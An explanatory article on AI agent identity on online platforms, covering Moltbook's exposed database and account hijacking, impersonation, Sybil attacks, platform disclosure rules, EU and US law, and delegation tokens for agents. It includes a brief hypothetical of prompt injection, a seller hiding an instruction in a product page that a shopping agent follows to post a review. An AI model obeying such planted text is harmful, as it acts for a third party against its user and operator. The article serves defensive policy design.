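# AI agent identity on online platforms: attribution, impersonation and the abuse of multiple identities

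## Agents, operators and accounts: what has to be identified

On an online platform, AI agent identity is the question of which AI agent carried out an action and which person or organisation is responsible for it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting, buying or voting, with little or no human approval of each step. Most current agents consist of a large language model and surrounding software. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step.

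Online platforms have always had false names and duplicate accounts. Agents make both much easier to create, because one operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for what it does) can run thousands of agents at once. A platform that cannot connect agents to their operators has trouble keeping a rule-breaker out and cannot tell whether a hundred votes come from a hundred parties or from one.

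### Moltbook's first week

Most of these difficulties arose on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, within days of its opening in late January 2026. Accounts post, comment and vote in topic communities and earn a reputation score called "karma". Agents do this through an API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another, while humans are meant only to read. The site soon reported about 1.5 million registered agents.

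*Hacking Moltbook*, published by the security firm Wiz at the beginning of February 2026, gives figures that work out at roughly 88 agents per human owner on Moltbook. Wiz's researchers found the address of the site's database, and a key to it, in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Publishing such a key is normal practice if the database has rules limiting which rows a stranger may read. Moltbook's had no such rules, so the researchers could open every table. The agents' table held about 1.5 million access tokens, and the table of human owners held about 17,000 entries.

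That ratio is an average, and a few people probably account for much of it, since the site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher behind the report, wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. If the 1.5 million includes his accounts, the rest come to about 59 per owner. Linking an agent to a human was also optional, as *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes, so many agents may have had no owner on file. The true number of people running agents could therefore be above 17,000, or below it if some people held several owner records. Either way, the account total did not show how many independent parties were on the site.

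The same tables let outsiders take over accounts. Each agent's row included its API token, and the server treated whoever sent that token as the agent. Wiz concluded that an attacker could hijack any account on the site with a single command. The database also accepted changes, which the researchers proved by editing a live post. They first contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and he closed the last gap at 01:00 the next morning, after several rounds of fixes. Moltbook also reset every agent's key, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. New keys stop further misuse, but posts, votes and karma from the period of exposure remain in doubt because the server could not have distinguished a forged post from a genuine one.

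### Five things behind one review

Moltbook kept records of agents and owners, but an ordinary action by an agent involves more parties than these. Suppose a customer, Ines, asks a shopping agent to buy her a kettle. A company called Basket runs the agent on a language model that it licenses from an AI laboratory. The agent buys the kettle and a week later posts a five-star review on the shop's website.

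| What there is to identify | In the example | Who can normally identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the trained system that produces the text and the decisions | The laboratory's language model | Basket and the laboratory |
| Instance: one running copy, with its own task and context | The copy that handled Ines's order | Basket |
| Account: the platform's record, with a name and a history | The reviewer's profile | The shop |
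| Operator: the party that runs the agent and answers for it | Basket | The shop, if registration asked for it |
| Principal: the party for whom the agent acts in this task | Ines | Basket, and perhaps the shop through the delivery address |

The shop can trace the review to an account with near certainty. The network address may show that the request came from Basket's servers, but it will not identify the instance, because thousands of copies share those servers, or the model, which Basket can replace overnight. The delivery address connects Ines to the kettle, but it is not evidence that she wanted a review.

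This matters because the account name alone does not show the shop why the agent wrote the review. Ines may have asked for five stars. Basket may have told all its agents to praise the goods of paying partners. Or the seller may have hidden a sentence in the product page that the agent took for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. A sensible shop would leave the review up in the first case, act against Basket in the second and act against the seller in the third.

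Sources differ on who should answer for an agent's actions. Reid and colleagues define the principal as the party on whose authority an agent acts and to whom its actions are ultimately attributed. One person fills both roles when running a personal agent at home. When a company runs agents for customers, the roles can belong to different parties, and under this definition Ines would seem to answer for instructions that Basket wrote. Evidence from Moltbook supports looking at the operator. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which operators set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and concludes that spam or manipulation from an agent may simply reflect its configuration. However, some operators leave their agents a good deal of latitude, so a bad post does not prove that the operator asked for it.

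Meta's executives say over 10 million people in the United States and Canada created one of its Muse agents within about two months of the September 2026 launch, according to Finance.ua's *Meta хоче об’єднати мільярди ШІ-агентів Muse в одну мережу*. The article also reports that more than a quarter of users shop through their agents. Amazon has blocked Muse agents from buying on its site, citing concerns about how they handle credentials and account information.

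### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

Platforms check three separate things about an action, and success on one check can hide a failure on another. Authentication establishes whether a request comes from the same party as before. It usually relies on a credential, which proves the right to use an account, such as a token or a private key. Authorisation establishes whether that party may do what it requests. Attribution establishes which agent acted and who is responsible.

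An intruder with a copied Moltbook token would have passed authentication, because the server checked only the token. Authorisation would also have succeeded, because the account had permission to post. Attribution would have failed, because the post would have been recorded under an agent whose owner knew nothing about it. In the kettle example, the credential is genuine but the authorisation is weak, because Ines approved a purchase and perhaps nothing more. Payment companies have started to make some of this information visible. Reid and colleagues cite Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, which lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that a purchase was made by an agent rather than by the cardholder in person.

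Attribution is harder when an agent starts further instances to do parts of a job. Reid and colleagues would generally give these instances only a subset of the parent's permissions. They also point out that a log supports attribution only if each entry is reliably bound to the agent that produced it. If all of Basket's instances share one key, the shop can trace an action to Basket but not to a particular instance, even with a complete log.

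### Three forms of impersonation

Impersonation means acting under someone else's identity or passing as a kind of actor one is not. On platforms built for people, the obvious case is an agent posing as a human. Readers there assume that reviewers and voters are people, and the rules are often written on the same assumption.

An agent can also pose as another agent and so inherit its reputation and contacts. The leaked Moltbook tokens made it possible to impersonate any account on the site, including those with the most karma.

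Finally, an outsider can pose as an agent's owner, either to the agent, which then follows the outsider's instructions, or to the platform, which then gives the outsider control of the account. Moltbook's database exposed the tokens that owners used to claim their agents, so an outsider could presumably have claimed an agent that no one had claimed yet.

Humans also posed as agents on Moltbook. Anyone could send the site a post directly, without using an AI system. Fortune (2026) reported Nagli's view that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person pretending to be one. Tran (2026) writes in *Lessons from Moltbook* that an account there could be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a script under human control or just a human, and that few reliable cues separated them.

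### The Sybil attack

A party can do damage by using many identities of its own, without impersonating anyone. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, analysed this problem in peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store one another's files or do one another's work without a central server. Such systems protect themselves by giving the same job to several members, but this fails if those members are secretly one machine. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, and the term now covers any case in which one party uses many identities to gain more influence than a single identity would give it.

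Douceur showed that, without a central trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, an unknown party can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large system can meet. This holds even if every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and nobody can break standard cryptography. Participants know each other only through messages, but each can authenticate itself by creating a cryptographic key and using it as a name that nobody else can forge. However, a participant can also create a thousand such keys. Douceur observes that most earlier research had examined whether identities were lasting and unforgeable but neglected whether they were distinct.

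The only direct proof that two identities are two parties is a task that one party could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of bandwidth, of storage and of computation. In the computational test, the challenger sends a random number, and the other side must find values which, combined with that number and run through a hash function (a standard scrambling calculation), give a result ending in a set number of zeros. In binary, each further zero doubles the work, while checking an answer takes a single calculation. Four short proofs set out how far such tests can go:

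- **Unequal resources.** An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present at least ρ identities. If the puzzle has to be solvable on a cheap phone, someone with the computing power of 1,000 cheap phones can pass 1,000 times.
- **Tests at different times.** If the tests are not simultaneous, the number of identities has no limit. The attacker solves one puzzle, and the same processors are then free for the next.
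- **Vouching.** Suppose that a newcomer gets in when q existing members vouch for it. A group of attackers that controls q identities, either because it has q members or because it has the computing power to pass the entry test q times, can then admit as many false identities as it likes.
- **Uncoordinated vouching.** If the honest members do not run their tests at the same time, even the weakest attacker can approach separate groups of q members under separate names. With |C| honest members it obtains |C|/q identities, rounded down. For 10,000 members and q = 50 that is 200. A system that can tolerate one hostile identity in three could then tolerate only one hostile party in 600.

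Avoiding these results would require that all participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone test all identities at the same moment, and that the number of participants needed to vouch for an identity exceed the number of attackers in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at scale, which leaves a central authority as the remaining option. The authority may be explicit, such as a company that issues certificates, or implicit, such as the bodies that allocate internet addresses when a system uses those addresses to tell its members apart. Douceur warns that a system that relies on an implicit authority can lose its protection through a change made elsewhere for unrelated reasons.

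A website has an advantage over a peer-to-peer network because it issues the accounts itself. But central control is of little use unless somebody checks that different accounts belong to different parties. Moltbook, for example, had a central server but made no such check. A platform can do the checking itself, rely on someone else's (a government document, a phone company's records), or require something scarce for each identity, such as money or computation. Money has one advantage over a computational puzzle: it can be spent only once, while a processor can be reused for the next account. But a fee only limits the number of identities to what the attacker's budget allows. At one dollar per account, a thousand false voters cost $1,000, which may be cheap for a seller who wants good ratings, and the fee annoys every honest newcomer.

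*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers on the problem and found no general solution. The most common proposal was still the resource test, which Douceur had shown to be inadequate in practice. Platforms therefore also look for links between accounts that already exist. Identities that are easy to create also help repeat offenders, who can drop a name with a bad record and start again with a clean one, a practice called whitewashing.

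### What agents change

Douceur opened his paper by quoting the researcher Judith Donath, who reported a claim that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy did limit the number, because although scripts could register accounts long before language models existed, an account that argued, answered questions and remembered earlier conversations needed a person to run it. Tran makes this point about earlier influence operations, which relied on either human labour or fragile automation.

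If a convincing persona takes about 15 minutes of attention a day, someone working eight hours can keep up about 32 of them. Moltbook's average of 88 would take 22 hours. The site's instructions recommend that an agent return every 30 minutes to read, reply and vote, or more than 4,200 visits a day for 88 agents. No person could do that by hand, but software can. In Douceur's terms, ρ used to depend largely on how many people an attacker could employ, but now depends on how much computing the attacker can buy.

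Moltbook is weaker evidence for this than its number of registered accounts suggests. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 distinct agents in data collected up to 29 March, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active ones. TechRadar puts the registered total at roughly 2.8 million when the site was sold in March, so about 94% of accounts had left little or no trace. The episode shows that registering identities in bulk was easy, but reveals much less about how many convincing personas one operator was maintaining. For some abuses this hardly matters, because an account can vote without posting anything.

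### Moltbook under Meta

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta was attracted partly by the site's approach to identity. Meta executive Vishal Shah, quoted in The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, said the Moltbook team had built "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

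New terms of service followed within days. They make users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*. Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios* adds that this applies however much control the user had and whether or not they knew of the action. Holding users responsible in practice, however, depends on the platform knowing who they are.

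Moltbook was still running in October. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica* (2026) reports that an owner now claims an agent by confirming an email address and publishing a code on X. Moltbook therefore relies on X as an implicit authority of the kind Douceur warned about, and its check can be no stronger than X's own control over duplicate accounts. Moltbook now also screens posts with a "reverse captcha", a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a person, but Exame points out that a human can have an AI program solve it.

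Activity has also become very concentrated. In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, up from 6% for the top ten in the first weeks. One of them averaged 410 posts a day, although the published limit of one every 30 minutes allows only 48. Exame could not establish whether that account had an exemption. On 1 October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) had a verified link to a human. The new terms assign responsibility for the other 2.7 million to owners whom the registry does not identify.

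## Writing the rules for agent accounts

Before a platform checks anyone's identity, it has to decide which agents to allow. It can exclude agents, admit them after approval, admit any that declare themselves, or confine them to a separate interface. Most large platforms combine several of these policies, and the choice affects how much checking they have to do later.

### Exclusion and approval

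A ban on agents is the easiest rule to write, and it is easy to justify on a site where people expect to deal with people. It also has serious drawbacks. The platform loses useful software, such as programs that remove spam, and it learns nothing about the agents that stay, because their operators have to pass them off as people. Amazon, X, Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and Moltbook all admit some automated activity and have narrower bans. GitHub, for example, lets software use accounts but not open them. The English-language Wikipedia adopted a guideline in March 2026 that prohibits editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation.

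Wikipedia requires approval for automated accounts. An operator describes the proposed task in public, a group of experienced volunteers examines it, and a supervised trial usually follows before the bot may run unsupervised. Approval covers only the stated task. Administrators can block a bot that runs without approval, as they did with an AI agent called TomWikiAssist.

Approval lets a platform catch a badly designed bot before it does damage, and leaves a record of who is responsible. The main drawback is the time reviewers spend. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit had about 14,000 registered apps by early October. If each took two hours to review, the job would occupy about 16 people for a year. Approval works better for a program that repairs broken links than for a general-purpose agent, whose operator can give it a new purpose the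 day after approval by editing a text file.

### Admission by declaration

Declaration is much cheaper, because the operator only has to add a label and nobody has to review the agent. Amazon takes this approach, while keeping the right to turn any agent away. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), which apply to shoppers, define an agent as software or a service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for any person or entity. The agent must give its name in the user agent string, a line of text that accompanies each web request and normally identifies the browser. It must also:

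- answer truthfully if anyone tries to find out whether it is a human or a computer;
- not imitate human typing or browsing, or solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to separate people from computers);
- not get around any measure that Amazon uses to block or limit agents;
- stay away once Amazon has asked it to.

ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, still found the clause on agents in Amazon's conditions on 14 September 2026.

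Amazon sellers have had similar duties since 4 March 2026. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires agents to identify themselves as automated, comply with a new Agent Policy at all times, and stop access if Amazon requests it. PPC Land sees the change as an extension of Amazon's campaign against covert agents, which had already led Amazon to sue the AI company Perplexity. Some sellers were unsure what the rule covered. One asked about ordinary software that fetches new orders and sends back tracking numbers, and another asked about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. A broad definition of "agent" leaves fewer loopholes, but it can impose duties on software that had raised no concerns.

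A more basic gap in Amazon's naming rule is that the string contains the agent's name but not its operator's. If Basket's shopping agent sends "Agent/KettleFinder", Amazon still has to find out that Basket runs it. Any other program can send the same text, so the string does not prove which agent sent it.

X's *Developer Agreement* pages require automated accounts to carry labels and use the official API, which rules out agents that operate the website through a browser. X's *Authenticity* (2025), a policy on fake accounts and manipulation, allows one user to run up to ten accounts for different purposes but prohibits using several of them to engage with the same post or poll. It also prohibits large numbers of duplicate or false reports, whether a person or a program submits them. Law enforcement bodies and non-governmental organisations may automate their reports with X's consent.

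The code-hosting site GitHub ties each automated account to a person. Under terms in effect since 27 April 2026, a "machine account" must have a human owner who sets it up, accepts the terms, provides a valid email address and is ultimately responsible for its actions, even if several people direct it. Each person may keep one free machine account alongside one free personal account. These rules make clear who should answer for a machine account, but GitHub may know that person only by an email address, because free accounts don't require a real name.

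### A separate interface

During 2026, Reddit has moved from labelling automated accounts towards giving them a separate interface. From 31 March, automated accounts were to carry an "App" label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also asked developers to register existing apps and encouraged them to use separate accounts for automation and personal use.

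In August Reddit announced that outside apps would have to move to its own Developer Platform, and offered a $1 million migration programme, according to The Next Web (2026). On 30 September it said it would stop accepting new requests for access to its public API on 31 October. On 12 January 2027 it will start closing access for developers who have neither registered nor responded to its messages, and in March 2027 it will start doing so for everyone else. Only partners with written agreements are exempt.

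A site can decide what each app on its own platform may do, record the app's actions and switch it off. Developers bear much of the burden. Rijo says those who must rebuild their tools or hold a paid agreement include moderators with helper bots, academic researchers and companies that monitor public opinion. Reddit also set 13 November as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let software read new posts without logging in. It offered a substitute for moderators' alerts but none for other uses. Developers had little time to plan, because Reddit was still promising limited public API access in August.

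Closing an API doesn't stop an agent that controls a browser from loading the same pages and pressing the same buttons as a person, so Reddit also has to look for agents among its ordinary accounts. Moltbook had the opposite problem, since people could post through the interface meant for agents. According to DigitalToday, Moltbook's original terms also made the AI agents themselves responsible for what they posted, which left no person or company to hold to account until the new terms of March 2026.

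### The rules compared

| Platform | Disclosure | Named operator | Number of accounts | Voting rights | After suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Agent's name in every web request | Not in the agent terms for shoppers; sellers give a legal name | No limit in the agent terms | No separate rule for agents' reviews | Agent must stay away once Amazon asks |
| X | Label on automated accounts | Real name not necessary on the profile | Up to ten, for different purposes | No use of several accounts on one post or poll | No new, repurposed or borrowed accounts |
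| Wikipedia | Separate, marked bot account | Operator's account appears on the bot's page | No fixed number, but each task needs approval | No second voice in a discussion through another account | No editing through another account during a block |
| GitHub | Separate machine account | Human owner with a valid email address | One free machine account per person | No rule in the account terms | No rule on replacements in the account terms |
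| Reddit | "App" label on the profile | Registration gives Reddit a contact | No fixed number; separate accounts encouraged | General ban on manipulating votes with software or several accounts | General ban on evasion through other accounts |
| Moltbook | Site meant for agents only | User answers for the agent, but most agents have no verified link to a person | No effective limit in its first week | Agents vote | Press reports of the new terms mention no rule |

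Disclosure is the most developed part of these rules. The voting rules mostly predate AI agents and deal with one party using several accounts, leaving open whether a single, properly labelled agent should have a vote. GitHub's limit on free accounts does less against ban evasion than it may appear to, because it restricts how many accounts a person holds at one time, and a closed account no longer counts towards the total.

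Amazon's seller accounts are the exception in requiring a named operator. An earlier version of the seller agreement already required a legal name, address, phone number, credit card and bank account, and it let Amazon withhold payments because of fraud on any other account the seller had operated. A marketplace that pays its sellers has a reason to collect these details, and the sellers have a reason to supply them, but discussion sites and their users usually have no such reasons.

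### Legal duties to disclose an AI system

The European Union now requires some disclosure by law under Article 50 of its AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, a reform in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest but left this date unchanged. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

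The provider of an AI system, meaning the company that develops it or puts it on the market, must make sure that people who interact directly with the system know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this duty and go further on agents than most platforms do. According to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will meet people must design it to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The information must come no later than the first interaction, and a notice hidden in terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act* notes.

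A platform cannot rely on this law alone. In the kettle example, the person on whose behalf the agent acts could well be Ines, so a compliant disclosure might name her and omit Basket. The duty may not apply to a vote or a bare star rating, since these might not count as direct interaction with a person. Enforcement is also split. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission's AI Office handles systems built into very large online platforms, and systems from companies that also provide the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities handle most others, probably including Basket, since it licenses its model from a laboratory.

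US state laws are narrower. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity with the aim of deceiving that person to promote a sale or influence an election. A clear disclosure avoids liability, and the law puts no duty on platforms. It could cover Basket's undisclosed praise for a partner's kettle, but its election provision does not count upvotes in online discussions as votes. Under amendments that Utah passed in 2025, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose it when a consumer clearly asks, and in advance for certain high-risk services.

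### Do disclosure rules bind only the honest?

Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EU guidelines, argues that those most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to apply a label. The duty to label then mainly binds operators who already meant to comply. The same objection applies to platform rules. On Amazon, an agent that names itself could even be at a disadvantage, because Amazon can block it with a simple filter on the user agent string that will miss an agent posing as an ordinary browser.

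The best reply is that a disclosure rule lets a platform act once it shows that an account is automated and unlabeled, without also having to show that the account posted spam, committed fraud or did some other harm. This helps most with votes and ratings, which have little or no content to judge. Reddit already works in roughly this way. If an account shows signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it and may restrict the account if it fails the check.

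Labels also make the search for covert agents more accurate. Suppose a site has 90,000 human accounts, 2,000 agents with honest operators and 8,000 covert agents. Its detector flags 80% of agents and 1% of human accounts. Without labels, it flags 8,900 accounts, of which 6,400 (72%) are covert agents. If the honest operators label their agents, the site can exclude those 2,000 from the search. The detector then flags 7,300 accounts, of which the same 6,400 (88%) are covert agents.

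However, the remaining 900 flagged accounts belong to people, so the site should ask for confirmation before it suspends anyone. The rule also does nothing about the 1,600 covert agents that the detector misses. Jacobs reports in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification* that the link-sharing site Digg shut down its app in early 2026 because it could not control a surge of bots. Reddit says it removes around 100,000 accounts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many it misses.

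A disclosure rule therefore seems worth having if the platform can detect a fair share of violations and honest operators gain something by complying. Reddit, for example, let developers who registered early qualify for a payment towards moving their apps, and it will cut off access for those who do not register.

### A model rule

The following rule would suit a discussion or review site that allows agents as long as they are declared. Its numbers are starting points that a site would adjust to its size and purpose.

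1. *An agent is software that posts, edits, votes, rates, reports or buys without a person approving each action.* This definition covers actions that affect other users. It leaves out a program that only downloads a seller's own orders, which was one of the uncertain cases under Amazon's wording.

2. *The operator labels each agent account before its first action, and the agent never denies being software. A missing label is sufficient reason to suspend the account.* A label on the account covers its votes as well as its posts. The second sentence lets moderators act against a covert agent without first proving that it did harm.

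3. *One person or organisation registers as the operator of each account, gives the platform working contact details and answers for what the account does.* The platform then has someone to contact even when the operator did not order the action. It need not publish the name, and it should keep no more data than it needs. The Moltbook leak exposed owners' email addresses and private messages, as Fortune reported.

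4. *An operator may run up to five agent accounts, each for a different stated purpose.* The limit applies to the operator, so that registering another agent does not create another allowance. Five lies between GitHub's one free machine account and X's ten accounts of any kind. A site that gives agents no vote could allow more.

5. *Agents do not vote, rate or report content unless the platform opens a particular process to them. In that case, each operator counts once.* If every account had a vote, an owner with Moltbook's average of 88 agents would have 88 votes. The exception leaves room for uses such as a trusted spam filter that reports posts to moderators.

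6. *The operator stops an agent within one hour of the platform's request. The platform gives a reason and considers appeals.* A platform can disable an account itself, but the agent may carry on through a browser or another account, so the operator needs a duty to stop it. At the pace of Moltbook's busiest account, 410 posts a day, an agent would publish about 17 more posts in that hour. The right to a reason and an appeal is missing from Amazon's agent terms, and it gives honest operators more confidence that declaring an agent will not simply get it blocked.

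7. *A suspension for the operator's own misconduct covers all of that operator's agents and any replacements. If an outsider took over the agent or planted instructions for it, the suspension covers only that account and ends once the operator has fixed the weakness.* Without the first sentence, an operator could undo a suspension by choosing a new name. The second deals with cases such as the kettle seller who hides an instruction in a product page. Basket would have to repair the agent that followed it, but its other agents could keep working.

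## Registering an agent and linking it to a responsible person

A platform that holds operators responsible for their agents needs a record of which agent belongs to which operator. The record starts with an identifier, a name or number the platform uses to recognise the same agent again. In the kettle example, where Basket's shopping agent bought a kettle for Ines and later reviewed it, the identifier could refer to any of four things.

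| Identifier attached to | In the example | What it lets the shop do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The laboratory's language model | Add checks for a model with a known flaw | Many other companies use the same model |
| Deployment: a model with one company's instructions and tools | Version 3 of Basket's shopping agent | Turn away a faulty version until Basket repairs it | One bad copy can get every customer's agent blocked |
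| Instance | The copy that handled Ines's order | Stop one hijacked copy or trace one complaint | Basket can start a new copy in seconds |
| Operator | Basket | Contact someone, limit the number of accounts, suspend them all | Does not show which copy acted |

The model rule's limit on accounts applies to the operator, but investigators usually need to identify the instance as well, so a platform has to link each instance to its operator.

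### An ID for each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifying individual instances of an AI system. For most purposes, an instance is one user's session with the system. They chose this level because two instances of the same system can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker takes over one of them. The paper compares an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single plane but also leads to information about that type of plane.

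Each ID has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier could have one part for the system and another for the instance, as in "basket-shopper:48213". The attributes can cover past behaviour (incidents involving the instance), properties (test results), context (the instructions it works under) and relationships (which instances started it and which it started). For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest a system card (the developer's description of the system and its limits), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to related instances.

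Two of their hypothetical cases show what this would add to ordinary accounts. In one, an agent that gathers recommendations across many websites malfunctions and starts to spam them. Any site can revoke the agent's access token, but the agent can continue on the others. If it presents the same ID everywhere, the company running it receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down. In the other, a user's agent starts several other agents, perhaps through different companies, to make scam calls. Links between their IDs lead investigators back to the first agent and its user. A careful scammer could break the link by copying one session's text into a new session by hand.

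An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. An encrypted connection prevents an attacker from altering the ID on its way to the shop. Basket can sign its IDs digitally to prevent an attacker from inventing one and attributing it to Basket. Preventing an attacker from copying a genuine ID and attaching it to another agent requires a link between the ID and the particular message, for example through signed web requests. Even a genuine ID can contain outdated information. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

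### Incentives and objections

An operator has little reason to give its agent an ID if the agent can do everything without one. Chan and colleagues expect pressure from governments and websites. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, and websites could slow down agents without IDs or let agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs. They cite HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, as a precedent. It became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

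They also hoped that websites would offer agents special interfaces that require an ID. In 2024 agents handled ordinary web pages badly, so a more reliable interface would have been an incentive to get an ID. That incentive is weaker now that agents can use a browser well.

ID requirements could shut out small developers and people who run agents on their own computers, because no company issues IDs for their agents. They would have to use a large provider or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs automatically, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with HTTPS certificates. This would remove most of the cost, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web domain, so an equivalent service for agents would not show who runs an agent or how many others that person has. Chan and colleagues would also let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps at a reduced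 rate, and recommend only limited experiments for now.

Surveillance is a more serious objection. If a personal agent keeps one ID across the web, companies can combine their records of it, as they do with cookies, and learn about its user's health, spending or politics. Governments could force the company that runs the agent to reveal the user. The paper suggests limiting sensitive attributes to those who need them, for example by revealing the user's identity only to public authorities, but concedes that a recipient could pass the information on. Using a different ID on each site would protect the user much better, but the company in the spam case would no longer see that all the complaints concerned one agent.

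### Delegation, step by step

An instance ID can identify the copy that handled Ines's order without showing what Ines allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, address this with a signed statement from the user. They build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without knowing the airline password, and on OpenID Connect, which adds a way to log in through an outside identity provider. For the kettle, the process would run as follows:

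1. **Ines identifies herself.** She logs in to the identity provider, which issues a user ID token, a signed record of who she is. This is the same token that websites already accept in everyday logins.
2. **The agent gets its own credential.** Ines registers the agent with the provider, or Basket's software does so in the background. The resulting agent ID token contains an identifier and can add a description of the system's abilities and limits.
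3. **Ines signs a delegation token.** It contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can substitute a different user or agent without breaking the match. It also sets an expiry date and limits. Ines might allow one kettle, from this shop, for at most $60, within seven days.
4. **The shop checks all three.** It verifies the signatures and the hashes, makes sure that Ines has not withdrawn her permission, and compares the request with the limits.

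The purchase passes these checks, but the review a week later fails because Ines's permission did not cover reviews and may have expired. The shop can reject it without judging whether the praise is sincere. The tokens do not show whether Basket ordered the review or the seller planted an instruction in the product page. They also do not prevent a bad decision within the limits, such as buying a poor kettle for $59. Basket's name is optional in this design, so a platform that wants to hold operators responsible would have to require it in the agent ID token.

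Limits on a price or a folder are easier to enforce than a broad instruction such as "look after my kitchen". South and colleagues reject plain-language instructions as the only safeguard, because a model can misread them or an attacker can manipulate it into ignoring them. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. The agent can ask for approval in unusual cases, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

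A provider that confirms every token can also log where Ines's agent goes, which is a privacy problem. The paper's alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the agent holds and presents directly. The agent can reveal only the part that is needed, such as the spending limit without Ines's name. South and colleagues consider the OpenID tools more mature, especially for withdrawing permission, and expect systems that combine the two approaches to be the most practical.

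Payment companies already have similar protocols. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. The paper also cites an extension to Google's protocol that makes each mandate usable only once, so a copied mandate cannot authorise a second payment.

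### Logging in with the user's password

The easier way to let an agent shop is to give it the account password. If Ines does this, the shop treats the agent as Ines. The agent can use her saved cards, read her old orders and post reviews, with no spending limit or expiry date. Changing the password is the only way she can be sure of locking it out. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls password sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" because it leaves gaps in accountability. If Ines disputes a purchase, the shop cannot tell from its log whether she or the agent made it.

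Logging in with a password also gives a platform no information about what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and shows it everything, including a specialist's video that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the written notes alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that some information was not used.

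NIST says businesses can cover many uses with existing standards, but it considers consumer agents harder because a shop has little control over which agents its customers choose and may mistake those agents for people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST also argues that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier. The three-token system meets that condition only if Basket handles the registration and Ines does little more than read and confirm her limits.

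### The NIST project

In a NIST concept paper published in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should last beyond a single task, how to issue and withdraw keys, and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's approval. They proposed a project to test existing standards on agents. These standards included OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

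The paper limited the first phase to agents inside businesses and left public-facing agents for possible later work. It excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, the kind that a discussion site or a shop mostly deals with.

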